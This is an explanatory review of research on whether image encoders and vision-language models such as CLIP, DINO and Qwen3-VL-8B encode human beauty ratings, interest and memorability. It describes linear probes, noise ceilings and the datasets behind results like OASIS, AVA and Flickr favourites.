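# Whether vision-language models capture shared human attention and aesthetic preference without being trained on them

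## What the question asks and how it is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a description of a photograph or an answer to a question about it. Developers train these models on large collections of images paired with text, and the training goal is based on how the two match. It does not include whether people find an image beautiful, whether they would stop to look at it, or where they would look. Researchers have found that they can still predict responses like these from the internal activity of VLMs and their image-processing networks, often using only a weighted sum of that activity.

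In *Neuroscience-Inspired Analyses of Visual Interestingness in Multimodal Transformers*, Immertreu, Abdullahu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. They concluded that "multimodal models implicitly capture population-level regularities of human attention and preference" with no training objective aimed at interest. Their evidence came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose users can mark pictures as favourites. A linear formula used the numbers in the model's last layer to predict how widely Flickr users favourited pictures of a given kind. It accounted for 57.5% of the variation among photographs not used to fit it.

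Immertreu and colleagues use "attention" to mean interest in a whole picture, which they infer from favourites, not from eye tracking. "Population-level" refers to an average or a count over many people. The models were not trained to predict attention or aesthetic preference, but this does not establish how much human opinion their training material contained.

### Ratings, choices, favourites and fixations

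An aesthetic rating is a person's score for how beautiful or appealing a picture is, and researchers usually average the scores of many raters. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) uses 900 photographs from the OASIS collection, each with a mean beauty rating from 100 to 110 people. These means are finely graded, which makes them well suited to prediction.

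A yes-or-no question can be too crude to measure interest. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) asked five online workers about each of 1,000 Flickr photographs, "Is this image interesting to you?" At least four of the five gave the same answer for 91.9% of the photographs, and in 99.9% of those cases the answer was yes. This left almost no variation to predict, so they switched to showing two photographs and asking which was more interesting. At least four of five workers agreed on 56.3% of 2,500 pairs. Random answers would produce that level of agreement on 37.5% of pairs, so the workers shared some taste, but not a great deal. Carelessness may account for part of the disagreement, since workers earned one cent per answer and often justified it with a single word such as "nice".

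Flickr users favourite pictures for their own reasons, not in response to a researcher's question. In *Commonly Interesting Images*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2024) gathered about 504,000 favourited images from 2,337 users. They used these to derive the Common Interestingness (CI) score, the share of users in the sample who favourited at least one image in a group of similar images. Immertreu and colleagues predicted this score. Counting people instead of clicks avoids one problem with raw popularity, which recommendation systems can inflate for some pictures and not for others.

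Favourites are also public and register only approval, and a picture without any may have had no viewers. Users seldom favourite pictures that hold their attention through disgust or threat, as Gygli, Grabner and colleagues pointed out in *The Interestingness of Images* (2013), although such pictures can be very interesting.

Researchers use an eye tracker to record fixations, the moments when a viewer's eyes rest on one spot in a picture. They pool the fixations of many viewers and blur them into a heatmap called a fixation map. People tend to look at the middle of a picture whatever it shows, so part of any fixation map has little to do with the picture's content. Because of this centre bias, a prediction that marks only the middle of every image already does fairly well. A fixation map compares places within one picture, so it doesn't show which of two pictures people prefer.

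### Interest, beauty and memorability

In the work on the CI score, an interesting image is one that attracts and holds attention. Beautiful images often do this, but an image doesn't have to be beautiful to be interesting. Gygli and colleagues' participants found a photograph of skulls interesting but not beautiful. Interest also depends on what the viewer knows. Abdullahu and Grabner mention Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square*, a painting that anyone could copy. It became interesting to certain people in 1915 because of its place in an argument about art, which can't be measured from the pixels.

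One set of 2,222 photographs, used by two groups of researchers, shows how far the measures can diverge. For each photograph, Isola, Xiao and colleagues, in *What makes a photograph memorable?*, asked 30 people whether it was aesthetic and 30 whether it was interesting. Beauty and interest had a rank correlation of 0.85, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). Gygli and colleagues collected new interest scores for the same photographs and found a correlation with beauty of only 0.59. Since the photographs were the same, the difference must come from the people or the way they were asked, so a finding about "interest" from one data set may not hold for another.

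Memorability is distinct from both beauty and interest. Isola and colleagues measured it with a game in which players watched a stream of photographs, one second each, and pressed a key whenever one repeated. A photograph's score is the share of players who noticed the repeat, and the average was 67.5%. The scores correlated at −0.36 with beauty and −0.23 with interest, so the more beautiful photographs were, if anything, easier to forget. When Isola and colleagues asked participants which photographs were memorable, their answers correlated strongly with beauty (0.83) and interest (0.86), but only weakly and negatively with what players remembered (−0.19).

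The pairwise choices showed the same opposition. For pairs where human workers mostly agreed on which photograph was more interesting, Abdullahu and Grabner checked whether existing prediction models picked the same one. A model of aesthetic quality did so for 68.3% of the pairs and the CI model for 69.6%. A memorability model did so for only 35.5%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

*Correlates of Image Memorability in Vision Encoders* (2025) describes several features of image-processing networks that predict memorability reasonably well, although the networks learned from neither kind of judgement. A network can therefore hold information about two properties even when images that score high on one tend to score low on the other. Predicting one of them does not show that the network has captured "human preference" in general, much less gaze.

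### How the models learn

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into vectors, or lists of numbers. Most current encoders cut the image into small square patches, give each patch a vector, and revise all the vectors through a series of layers. Researchers use encoders alone or as the first part of a vision-language model. What the vectors represent depends on how the encoder was trained, and three kinds of training matter for this question.

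A vision-only model learns from images without captions or category labels. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered versions of each photograph by cropping it and shifting its colours. It then trains a network to produce similar vectors for the two versions and different vectors for other photographs. DINO trains one copy of a network to match the output of a second copy that receives a different crop of the same image. Conwell and colleagues exclude networks trained to sort photographs into named categories, reasoning that the category names already introduce language.

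Contrastive image-text training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, uses pairs of images and captions; CLIP learned from 400 million of them. One encoder turns the images of a batch into vectors and another does the same for the captions. The software then computes a similarity s(i,j) between every image i and every caption j in the batch. For image i, training lowers the quantity

−log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ]

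where τ is a scaling constant. The quantity falls when the image's vector moves towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. A matching term does the same for each caption. Any property of a picture that helps to tell its caption from the others is therefore useful to the encoder, whether the property is the breed of a dog or the fact that people write "gorgeous" under pictures of that sort.

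In captioning, the model has to produce the caption word by word, which requires more than picking the right text out of a batch. Training raises the probability of each correct next word, given the image and the words so far.

A VLM usually combines these methods. Qwen3-VL-8B, as Immertreu and colleagues describe it, has a 27-layer image encoder with vectors of 1,152 numbers. A small connecting network, the projector, converts the encoder's output into vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size the language model uses for words. The language model then runs the image and word vectors together through 36 layers and produces text. The developers initialised the encoder from SigLIP-2, a relative of CLIP that Google trained on images and text. After the main training phase, developers post-train most VLMs on instructions, chosen answers or human preferences between answers.

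### Attention weights and human attention

The word "attention" has a technical sense in these networks that is easily confused with human attention. Each layer computes a new vector for every position by averaging information from the other positions. The attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, set how much each position counts in the average. Laid over the picture as a heatmap, the weights for the image patches look very much like a fixation map.

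The resemblance is not evidence that model attention and human gaze have the same cause. People see sharply only in a small central area, so they must move their eyes from place to place to see detail. An encoder processes all patches at once, at the same resolution. It also has no single attention map. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, so a model of ordinary size produces hundreds of maps, and researchers must choose among them or average them before comparing the model's attention with gaze. Some of these maps may well match where people look, but this has to be measured, and it is a separate question from whether the model's vectors predict interest in the picture as a whole.

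### The linear probe and its scores

The instrument in most of this research is the linear probe, a linear model that researchers fit to predict a human measure from a network's activity:

predicted score = w·h + b

Here h is the vector that the network produces for an image, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The expression w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the products. The network stays frozen, so fitting changes only w and b. A probe always learns from human scores, so "not trained on those judgements" describes only the frozen network.

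A probe can fit human scores even if the model's vectors contain no information about them. The vectors in the last layer of Qwen3-VL-8B have 4,096 numbers, so a probe on them has 4,097 adjustable values, and Immertreu and colleagues fitted theirs on 2,800 photographs. With more adjustable values than photographs, a probe can in general reproduce the scores exactly, even if someone has shuffled them at random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights or stop the fitting early, and they judge the probe on held-out images that played no part in the fitting. Immertreu and colleagues split 4,000 photographs into 2,800 for fitting, 600 for deciding when to stop, and 600 for the test.

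A small invented example shows how the scoring works. Suppose five held-out photographs have these mean beauty ratings and predictions:

| Photograph | People's mean rating | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 5 |

The correlation r measures how closely predictions and ratings rise and fall together, and here it is 0.79. (This is Pearson's correlation, which uses the values themselves; the rank correlation uses only their order.) R² compares the probe's errors with those of someone who guesses the overall mean every time:

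R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the ratings from their mean)

The squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances to 10, so R² = 0.60. The square of r is slightly higher, at 0.625. The two can differ much more. Adding one point to every prediction leaves r at 0.79, because the pattern is unchanged, but lowers R² to 0.10. Immertreu and colleagues report an R² of 0.575 and an r of 0.776, whose square is 0.602, so their probe had only a slight error of this kind. Still, a squared correlation from one paper and an R² from another are different quantities.

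Human data also contain noise, which no predictor can be expected to match. The noise ceiling is the best score a predictor could reach given how reliable the data are. The usual way to estimate reliability, as Bylinskii, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2021) describe in *Memorability*, is to split the participants into two random halves, compute every image's score in each half, correlate the two lists, then repeat with other splits and average the correlations. Since each half contains only half the people, many researchers apply the Spearman-Brown correction, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the full group.

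Suppose the two halves of the raters in the example correlate at 0.80. The correction gives a reliability of 1.6/1.8 = 0.889. Conwell and colleagues divide the squared correlation of the predictions by the squared reliability, so the probe explains 0.625/0.790, or 79%, of the explainable variance. This rule is somewhat generous because it sets the ceiling at how well one group of raters predicts another of the same size. A formula that perfectly predicted the average rating of an unlimited crowd would do better. Under the standard assumptions, its squared correlation with the ratings would equal the reliability itself, 0.889. Against that ceiling, the probe explains 70%.

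The choice hardly matters for the OASIS ratings, because their reliability is 0.988. It matters more for memorability, where Bylinskii and colleagues list consistencies between 0.68 and 0.83 for sets of images. One prediction model already equals the human consistency of 0.68 on a set of 60,000 images, though there may still be more to learn about them.

The 0.988 ceiling applies to the mean rating of a hundred or so people, and individuals agree much less. Assuming that the raters are interchangeable, the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula implies that two single raters would correlate at only about 0.44. A probe that comes close to the ceiling has therefore matched the average rating, but could still predict one person's ratings poorly.

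### What "not trained on it" can mean

Networks trained without an objective for beauty or interest still differ greatly in how much human judgement they absorbed in other ways. It is useful to grade them by that amount, and each model in the later sections has a place on this scale.

| Exposure to human judgement | What the training contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluative signal | Images alone | SimCLR, DINO |
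| Evaluative captions | Images with text that can praise them, but no ratings | CLIP |
| Preferences about answers | Images with text, then human choices between a model's answers | GPT-4o |
| Aesthetic labels | Ratings or comments that judge the images themselves | VILA |

VILA, the aesthetic model in the pairwise comparison above, shows why the wording of captions matters. Its developers trained it on users' comments on pictures from photography sites. These comments are text, like CLIP's captions, but the developers chose them because they contain judgments of photographs, so VILA belongs with the models that had direct aesthetic training. The difference between such comments and ordinary web captions is one of degree, because a caption like "breathtaking sunset over the bay" also praises what it describes.

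Post-training makes VLM results in particular harder to interpret. People who compare two answers to a question about a photograph may prefer the one that focuses on what they themselves would notice or admire, even though they are judging the answers rather than the photograph. Training on their choices could pass that preference on to the model. Immertreu and colleagues used the post-trained Instruct edition of Qwen3-VL-8B, so we can assume at least exposure to captions, and the model may also have been trained on such choices.

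The scale orders models by how directly their training exposed them to human judgements of pictures, not by how many judgements it included. Four hundred million captions might contain more aesthetic opinion than a modest set of ratings. Human choices shape even the top row's training data, because people decided which photographs to take and keep. Still, if a network trained only on images predicts beauty ratings well, written praise isn't necessary for predicting them, and no result from CLIP or a VLM could establish that.

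## Predicting beauty ratings from image encoders

Developers of image generators used CLIP to rate images for beauty before there was much published evidence that this worked. In 2022 the OpenAI team behind DALL-E 2, a system that makes pictures from captions, wanted an automatic measure of how attractive the system's pictures were. Following a procedure that Katherine Crowson had posted the year before, the team took a frozen CLIP encoder and fitted a linear probe to the ratings in AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a collection of about 255,000 photographs from a website where photographers score one another's work from 1 to 10. For each setting it wanted to compare, the team generated four pictures for each of 512 artistic captions and averaged the probe's predictions over all 2,048.

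These averages do not show that the probe was accurate, because the team did not compare them with people's ratings of the same pictures. *CLIP knows image aesthetics* (Hentschel, Kobs and Hotho, 2022) provided a proper test later that year.

### CLIP and the AVA photographs

At the time, most programs for scoring photographs started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into named categories. Developers then adjusted the network to fit the ratings. Hentschel and colleagues suspected that learning to sort pictures was the wrong preparation for rating them. A network trained to recognise a dog in any light learns to ignore lighting, which matters a great deal to how good a photograph looks. Captions, unlike category names, can mention lighting, style and composition, and some call the picture beautiful or ugly.

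They tested the idea on AVA in three steps, keeping 25,551 photographs for the final test. In the first step they fitted no weights at all. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space of vectors, so they compared each photograph with one favourable and one unfavourable phrase and took the difference:

score = cos(I, T₊) − cos(I, T₋)

Here I is the photograph's vector, T₊ the vector of a phrase such as "outstanding picture", and T₋ that of a phrase such as "horrible picture". The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score correlated at 0.453 with people's mean ratings. Human ratings played a small part in this result, because Hentschel and colleagues tried all 324 pairings of 27 favourable and 12 unfavourable adjectives and kept the one that best matched the ratings of the training photographs. When they added the names of 1,000 ImageNet categories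 to the phrases as content words, the correlation rose to 0.554.

In the second step, they fitted linear probes to the 768 values in the encoder's last hidden layer and to the same layer of a network with a nearly identical design, trained to classify ImageNet images. In the third step, they retrained all the weights of both networks on the AVA ratings. This gives a useful upper benchmark for the probe, though it no longer tests what the networks had learned without such training.

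| Method | Correctly placed above or below 5 | Rank correlation | Correlation r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "above 5" | 70.3% | – | – |
| CLIP, one pair of phrases | 72.5% | 0.435 | 0.453 |
| CLIP, phrases with content words, averaged | 75.6% | 0.539 | 0.554 |
| ImageNet network, linear probe | 76.7% | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 80.0% | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| ImageNet network, fully retrained | 79.3% | 0.660 | 0.675 |
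| CLIP, fully retrained | 81.6% | 0.731 | 0.741 |

The percentages overstate how well all the methods perform because most AVA photographs have a mean rating above 5, so the correlations are more informative. A linear readout of frozen CLIP did slightly better than an ImageNet network fully fine-tuned on the ratings. Fine-tuning CLIP itself raised the squared correlation only from 0.48 to 0.55, so the linear readout already captured most of what this encoder could learn about AVA scores.

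CLIP was also trained on far more images, about 400 million against 14 million. To check whether this explained the gap, Hentschel and colleagues compared four networks of another design, ResNet-50. The one trained on ImageNet categories reached a rank correlation of 0.554. Two others were trained on a similar number of captioned images. The one trained on 12 million image-text pairs from the web reached 0.623, and the one trained on 15 million from Flickr reached 0.662. OpenAI's version, trained on 400 million pairs, reached 0.674. The number of training images therefore mattered little for a network of this size.

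The choice of pictures probably mattered more. The two smaller caption-trained networks differ by 0.039, which is over half of the 0.069 gap between the weaker of them and the ImageNet network. Flickr photographs may be more like the ones in AVA. The comparison is also between captions and category names, which are both language. Researchers therefore had to test networks trained without any language to find out whether an encoder needs it.

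### Encoders trained without captions or labels

Conwell and colleagues predicted the mean beauty ratings of the 900 OASIS photographs. They ran each photograph through a frozen network, recorded the activity after every operation, and fitted a separate linear probe for each operation. They compressed layers that were too large to handle directly into 5,830 random weighted sums of the original numbers, enough to keep the distance between any two photographs within about 10% of its true value.

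They then used ridge regression, which chooses the weights β that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ·β)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where yᵢ is the mean rating of photograph i, pᵢ is its compressed activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. They picked λ = 10,000 by trying values on AlexNet, an older network that they then left out of the results. For each photograph they fitted the weights on the other 899 and predicted the one left out. The layer's score is the share of explainable variance that the 900 predictions account for.

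Each network's overall score is the score of its best layer. This inflates the score, because the layer is chosen and scored on the same photographs, and a network with more layers has more chances to score well by luck. The inflation is probably small, because accuracy rises fairly steadily with depth and the final layer is often the best.

The 18 vision-only networks in the sample, including SimCLR and DINO, explained 60.7% of the explainable variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77 with the mean ratings. The best was SEER, which Facebook trained on roughly a billion images without captions or labels. It explained 74.6%, a correlation of about 0.85. Although none of these networks were trained on text, a weighted sum of their activity recovered most of what about a hundred people agreed on.

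This preprint repeated part of a larger project, published in *PNAS* as *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025). The journal study covers 180 networks and adds ratings of how pleasant and arousing people found the OASIS photographs. It also adds more than 500 pictures of artworks, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty. Several of its controls are relevant to explaining the vision-only result.

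Conwell and colleagues tested whether the result depends on learning by comparing 72 ImageNet-trained networks with untrained copies. Even a network with random weights transforms the image in thousands of ways, and a probe might find some of them useful. No untrained copy beat its trained partner on any kind of rating, and the differences were very large. Later layers also predicted the ratings better than early ones. Over all the ratings, the correlation rose by about 0.42 from the first layer to the last, and on the OASIS beauty ratings, the best layer was on average 96% of the way through the network. Early layers already respond to edges and colours, so a probe that relied on bright colours alone would not be expected to improve so much by the last layer.

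Category names were also unnecessary. The journal study compared networks trained to name ImageNet's categories with 22 trained on the same pictures without the names. Averaged over all the ratings, the two groups' predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.685 and 0.688, respectively. Training without names also tends to group pictures of similar things, and the probe may rely on those groups, so the study doesn't conclude that these networks lack category information.

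Results from another group of 24 networks support this reading. The networks share an architecture and were trained on the same 4.5 million pictures of indoor scenes, but for different tasks, such as finding edges or estimating depth. The two trained to recognise objects and scenes predicted every set of ratings best. All 24 did worse than networks of the same architecture trained on more varied pictures, so variety in the training pictures seems to help too.

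The probes learned more than which broad categories of picture people like, because their predictions also worked within single categories. This matters especially for OASIS, whose photographs were chosen to range from pleasant to unpleasant, so a probe might otherwise succeed just by recognising pleasant subjects. Averaged over the 72 ImageNet-trained networks and the three kinds of rating, the correlation was 0.756 among OASIS landscapes and 0.608 among pictures of people. In the second set, where people rated only beauty, it was 0.884 among faces and 0.451 among artworks. Agreement between raters was also low for the artworks. These figures do not isolate the effects of composition or light, because subject matter still varies within a category. Landscapes, for example, range from beaches to car parks.

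### Adding captions while keeping the photographs the same

On the OASIS beauty ratings, OpenAI's CLIP encoders explained between 80.5% and 87% of the explainable variance, more than any vision-only network. The captions used in training could account for this advantage, but CLIP also differs from the other networks in its architecture and its training images, which OpenAI collected itself and has not released. SEER learned from more than twice as many images, so the number of images does not fully explain CLIP's advantage, but their selection could. People may be more likely to post and describe the kinds of photographs that researchers later ask others to rate.

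Conwell and colleagues therefore turned to a family of nine networks from Facebook that removes most of these differences. All nine learned from the same 15 million Flickr photographs, and they come in three sizes of one architecture. At each size there are three networks:

- one trained like SimCLR, on the photographs alone
- one trained like CLIP, on the photographs and their captions
- one trained on both tasks at once, a method called SLIP

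In the 2024 preprint, Conwell and colleagues averaged the results over the three sizes. Caption training beat image-only training by 0.0098, or about one percentage point of explainable variance. The 95% interval runs from −0.027 to 0.041, so the true difference could be zero or favour image-only training. Training on both tasks beat image-only training by 0.067, with an interval from 0.037 to 0.096.

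This comparison is better evidence about the effect of captions than CLIP's higher raw score, which could also reflect everything else about CLIP. If an encoder learned about beauty mainly from what people write, the caption-trained networks should have clearly outperformed the networks trained on the same photographs without captions, but they didn't. Even the top of the interval, about four points, is far below the 20 to 26 points between the average vision-only network and OpenAI's encoders. Captions did add something when combined with purely visual training, which suggests that each kind of training picks up information that the other misses.

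In the journal study, which reports results for all the kinds of rating and not just OASIS beauty, caption training did slightly better than image-only training in the smallest networks (by 0.041) and the largest (by 0.046), with intervals that exclude zero. In the middle size the difference was −0.009, with an interval that includes zero. In the preprint, caption training was slightly better in the small and middle sizes and slightly worse in the large one. Because the effect changes direction with the size of the network and the choice of ratings, it is hard to draw firm conclusions from it. Training on both tasks worked best in both versions.

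The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. Conwell and colleagues obtained them by resampling the raters, which shows how the result might change with a different group of people, but not with other photographs or after retraining the nine networks from new random starts. There is only one network for each combination of size and method, and two training runs of the same method can end up somewhat different. A gap of one point, or even four, could come from differences between runs.

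The benefit of the combined training also has more than one possible explanation. The SLIP networks were trained on two tasks per photograph and the others on one, so a second visual task might have helped as much as captions did. If the captions did help, they may have done so by drawing attention to objects and relations in the scene or by stating an opinion. Conwell and colleagues call for a future test that controls for emotional words in captions. The probe can't separate these possibilities because doing so requires evidence about the training text.

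Even the combined networks performed worse than OpenAI's. In the journal study, the largest SLIP network scored 0.121 higher than its caption-only counterpart, and OpenAI's CLIP of similar size scored another 0.121 higher. The paper prints the same figure and interval for both gaps, so one of them may be a copying error. Conwell and colleagues take the second gap as a sign that the choice of training pictures still matters. On AVA, however, increasing the training set from 15 million pairs to 400 million had improved a ResNet-50's rank correlation by only 0.012. Perhaps only large networks can make use of so much more data, although the two results also use different ratings and measures of success.

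### How much of the signal survives in a caption

Another way to test what language contributes is to turn the photograph into words and measure how much of the prediction remains. Conwell and colleagues started with a CLIP encoder whose vectors explained 84.8% of the explainable variance in beauty ratings. A projector converted each vector into ten word vectors for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which wrote a caption for the photograph.

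When GPT-2 worked from those ten vectors, a probe on its layers explained at most 85.3%. The language model had neither lost the information about beauty nor made more of it available. The score fell to 38.6% when GPT-2 received only the finished caption, without the vectors from the photograph. A count of which words appeared in the caption, ignoring their order, explained 19.4%.

The loss might come from poor captions or from the language model that encoded them, so the researchers tried other combinations. They generated captions with two more systems: CLIP-Caption-Reward, which learns to write captions that CLIP rates as a good match, and GIT, which doesn't use CLIP. To turn the captions back into vectors, they used GPT-2, the larger GPT-2 XL, and Sentence-BERT, which is designed to represent the meaning of whole sentences. The table entries are percentages of explainable variance. The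 CLIP encoder scored 82.7% on the photographs themselves in this comparison.

| Captions written by | Read by GPT-2 | Read by GPT-2 XL | Read by Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap (the original system) | 38.6 | 38.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP-Caption-Reward | 46.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| GIT | 42.4 | 47.8 | 59.9 |

The text of the preprint gives the best result as 58% instead of 59.9%, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. In the first row, the captions are the same in all three columns, yet Sentence-BERT scores 13 points higher than GPT-2. The 38.6% figure therefore measures how much information GPT-2, a rather unsuitable model, could extract from the captions, not how much they contained.

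With the best pair, a short machine-written description predicts beauty almost three-quarters as well as the encoder does. Since the description mostly lists what is in the picture, this suggests that subject matter accounts for much of what people agree on in OASIS. However, we can't subtract one score from the other to find a "purely visual" share of beauty, because the photograph and its description contain some of the same information, such as the presence of a beach.

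Conwell and colleagues suggest that the gap between predictions from a picture and predictions from its description could measure how much of beauty words can't capture. For now, it measures how much these captioning systems miss. A person describing the light on the water might close more of the gap, and the steady gains from better software show no sign of reaching a limit. The experiment does show that the encoder's vectors contain information about beauty that ordinary captions leave out, so a probe on them is not just using the information a caption would contain.

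GPT-2 added nothing, but the language models inside newer VLMs may. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) reports that more aesthetic attributes are predicted better from language-model layers than from the image encoder's layers.

### Newer encoders and other pictures

Predictions from the same version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, have a correlation of 0.694 with AVA ratings and about 0.91 with OASIS ratings. The AVA probe had nearly 230,000 photographs to learn from and the OASIS probe had 899, so the difference must be partly due to the pictures. Photographers chose to submit the AVA images for others to judge, and the images' mean scores lie close together. In *Projecting Beauty* (Kovalenko, Rusnak and colleagues, 2026), a baseline that predicts the overall AVA mean for every photograph has a typical error of only 0.73 points on the ten-point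 scale. Telling a good photograph from a slightly better one is harder than telling a lake from a dirty street, and it depends more on how someone took the picture.

AVA is therefore a demanding test for networks that learned without captions. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted linear probes to seven frozen encoders. They used both AVA and KonIQ-10k, whose ratings concern image quality (faults such as blur and noise) more than beauty. The table gives rank correlations on held-out images.

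| Encoder | Training | AVA | KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images only | 0.566 | 0.681 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.589 | 0.739 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 0.609 | 0.713 |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Images and captions | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Images and captions | 0.710 | 0.790 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | Images and captions | 0.750 | 0.860 |

Untrained versions of these encoders averaged 0.156 on AVA, so the vision-only DINOv2 holds a good deal of information about photographers' scores. On KonIQ-10k the untrained average was 0.435, presumably because even random filters respond to blur. A more flexible, nonlinear readout raised the AVA average over all seven encoders only from 0.653 to 0.692, so the linear probes missed little of the information in the vectors. DINOv2 still came last, and every CLIP encoder did better than every non-CLIP network.

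This looks different from OASIS, where vision-only networks predicted ratings about as well as those that had learned category names. One explanation is that a network trained to treat differently cropped or coloured copies of a photograph alike may discard framing and colour. That loss matters little for predicting whether people prefer a lake to a dirty street, but it could matter more on AVA. This explanation is untested. The seven encoders also differ in their training pictures, so their ranking, like CLIP's raw advantage on OASIS, may reflect those differences.

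A newer vision-only network reverses the order. Kovalenko and colleagues fitted small nonlinear networks to the frozen features of five encoders and tested them on held-out AVA photographs. DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, had the highest correlation, at 0.757. Three encoders trained on images and text followed, with Google's TIPS at 0.731, SigLIP-2 at 0.693 and Meta's Perception Encoder at 0.634. RADSeg, which combines features from several other encoders, reached only 0.196.

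This ranking is no fairer than the previous one. For DINOv3, TIPS and RADSeg, the readout used the vectors of individual image patches. SigLIP-2 and the Perception Encoder give one vector per image, so Kovalenko and colleagues used a segmentation program to cut each photograph into regions and fed these in separately, outlined in red against a faded background. That treatment may well damage the impression of the whole photograph. But the result for DINOv3 does not depend on this comparison. Its readout had 57% less squared error than always guessing the mean, so a network trained without captions can predict even AVA scores well, at least when the readout is slightly nonlinear and has access to the patches.

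A probe that predicts beauty ratings for one set of pictures may fail on another. In the journal study, Conwell and colleagues fitted probes to the OASIS landscapes and used them to predict beauty ratings of the landscapes in their second set. The average correlation was 0.45, and it was 0.47 when they fitted probes to the second set's landscapes and tested them on the OASIS ones. Probes fitted to faces barely predicted ratings of the OASIS photographs, with a correlation of 0.055, evidently because the weights had captured what makes a face attractive rather than beauty in general.

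Kovalenko and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied their AVA readouts to computer-rendered views of scanned churches and city blocks. Readouts that had all done reasonably well on photographs gave high scores to different parts of the buildings. No one has collected human ratings of these scenes, so we don't know which readout, if any, is right. Individual taste also carries over only partly between domains. In *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), 129 people rated artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos. When models used a person's ratings in one domain to predict their ratings in another, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.28, about 60% of what was possible with ratings from the target domain.

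Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, draws a much larger conclusion from the success of different encoders. He checked whether an AVA photograph's nearest neighbours in one network were also its nearest neighbours in another. DINOv2's neighbours overlapped more with those of CLIP, and with those of a vision-only network called VICReg, for highly rated photographs than for poorly rated ones. Rusnak argues that beauty must have a basis in reality that different networks detect, and is not only a social convention.

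A more mundane difference could also explain this result. Highly rated photographs tend to have a clear subject in good light, which makes it easier for any competent network to identify what they resemble. The agreement would then reflect how easy the pictures are to recognize, a quality photographers also favor. Rusnak's measure also doesn't test whether either network places beautiful pictures near each other, or whether a probe could distinguish them from the rest.

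His comparison agrees with the rest of the evidence on one point, that networks trained with and without captions end up with a good deal in common. An encoder doesn't need captions to predict beauty ratings, since many well-tested vision-only networks now predict them on two quite different kinds of photograph. Captions probably also help, but the evidence for that is thinner. Only the nine Facebook networks were all trained on the same photographs, and there the reliable gain came from adding captions to visual training, not from replacing it. The gain was about seven points, on a task where training on images alone already accounted for most of the explainable variation in ratings.

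## Interest and aesthetic attributes inside vision-language models

Image encoders hold so much information about beauty ratings that a probe should recover some of it from a complete vision-language model. It is less clear what the language model does with this information, or whether its vectors reflect how people respond to a picture or only what the picture shows. Immertreu and colleagues looked for common interest inside Qwen3-VL-8B, using a score for each kind of picture. Koki Ryu and Hitomi Yanaka, in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, used ratings of single pictures, some of them from individual people. This difference in the human data largely determines what each study can show.

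### How favourites become a score

For the Common Interestingness (CI) score, Abdullahu and Grabner chose Flickr users at random from those with at least ten public favourites, and took no more than 1,000 favourites from any one of them. They turned these images into scores in four steps:

1. A CLIP encoder converts each image into a vector of 768 numbers. Pictures of similar things get similar vectors.
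2. A program called UMAP compresses each vector to seven numbers while trying to keep neighbouring images close together. A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorts the images into 200 groups.
3. For each group, the researchers count the users who favourited at least one of its images and divide by the number of users in the sample: CI(g) = U(g) / 2,337.
4. They merge groups that contain similar images and attract many of the same people, and repeat this until no more pairs qualify. This leaves 119 groups.

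Two groups qualify for merging if the users who like both make up more than a quarter of the users who like either. Cats and dogs, for example, started in separate groups, but these were merged because about 60% of the users who favourited cat pictures had also favourited dog pictures.

A group of scenic landscapes, forests and sunsets has the highest score, 0.65. Star Wars figurines score 0.14. A low score means that a kind of picture has niche appeal, not that it is dull, because every image in the collection was favourited by at least one person. Pictures of chess games or wrestling, for example, may appeal strongly to a small group of people.

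Abdullahu and Grabner divided the collection into three equal parts to see what distinguishes high scores from low ones. Software, not people, supplied the aesthetic scores and emotions in this table.

| | Common interest | Intermediate | Niche interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 14 | 22 | 83 |
| Most frequent labels | Flower, tree | Clothing, person | Clothing, person |
| Median aesthetic score (VILA) | 55.5 | 47.8 | 46.7 |
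| Images matched to a positive emotion (CLIP) | 89% | 78% | 69% |
| Share of Flickr's own "Interestingness" selection | 77% | 17% | 6% |

The common and niche parts differ clearly in subject matter. The label "tree" makes up 4.6% of object labels in the common part and 1.3% in the niche part, while "person" makes up 2.2% and 5.6%. The parts overlap much more in aesthetic quality, with the middle half of aesthetic scores running from 47 to 64 in the common part and from 38 to 55 in the niche part.

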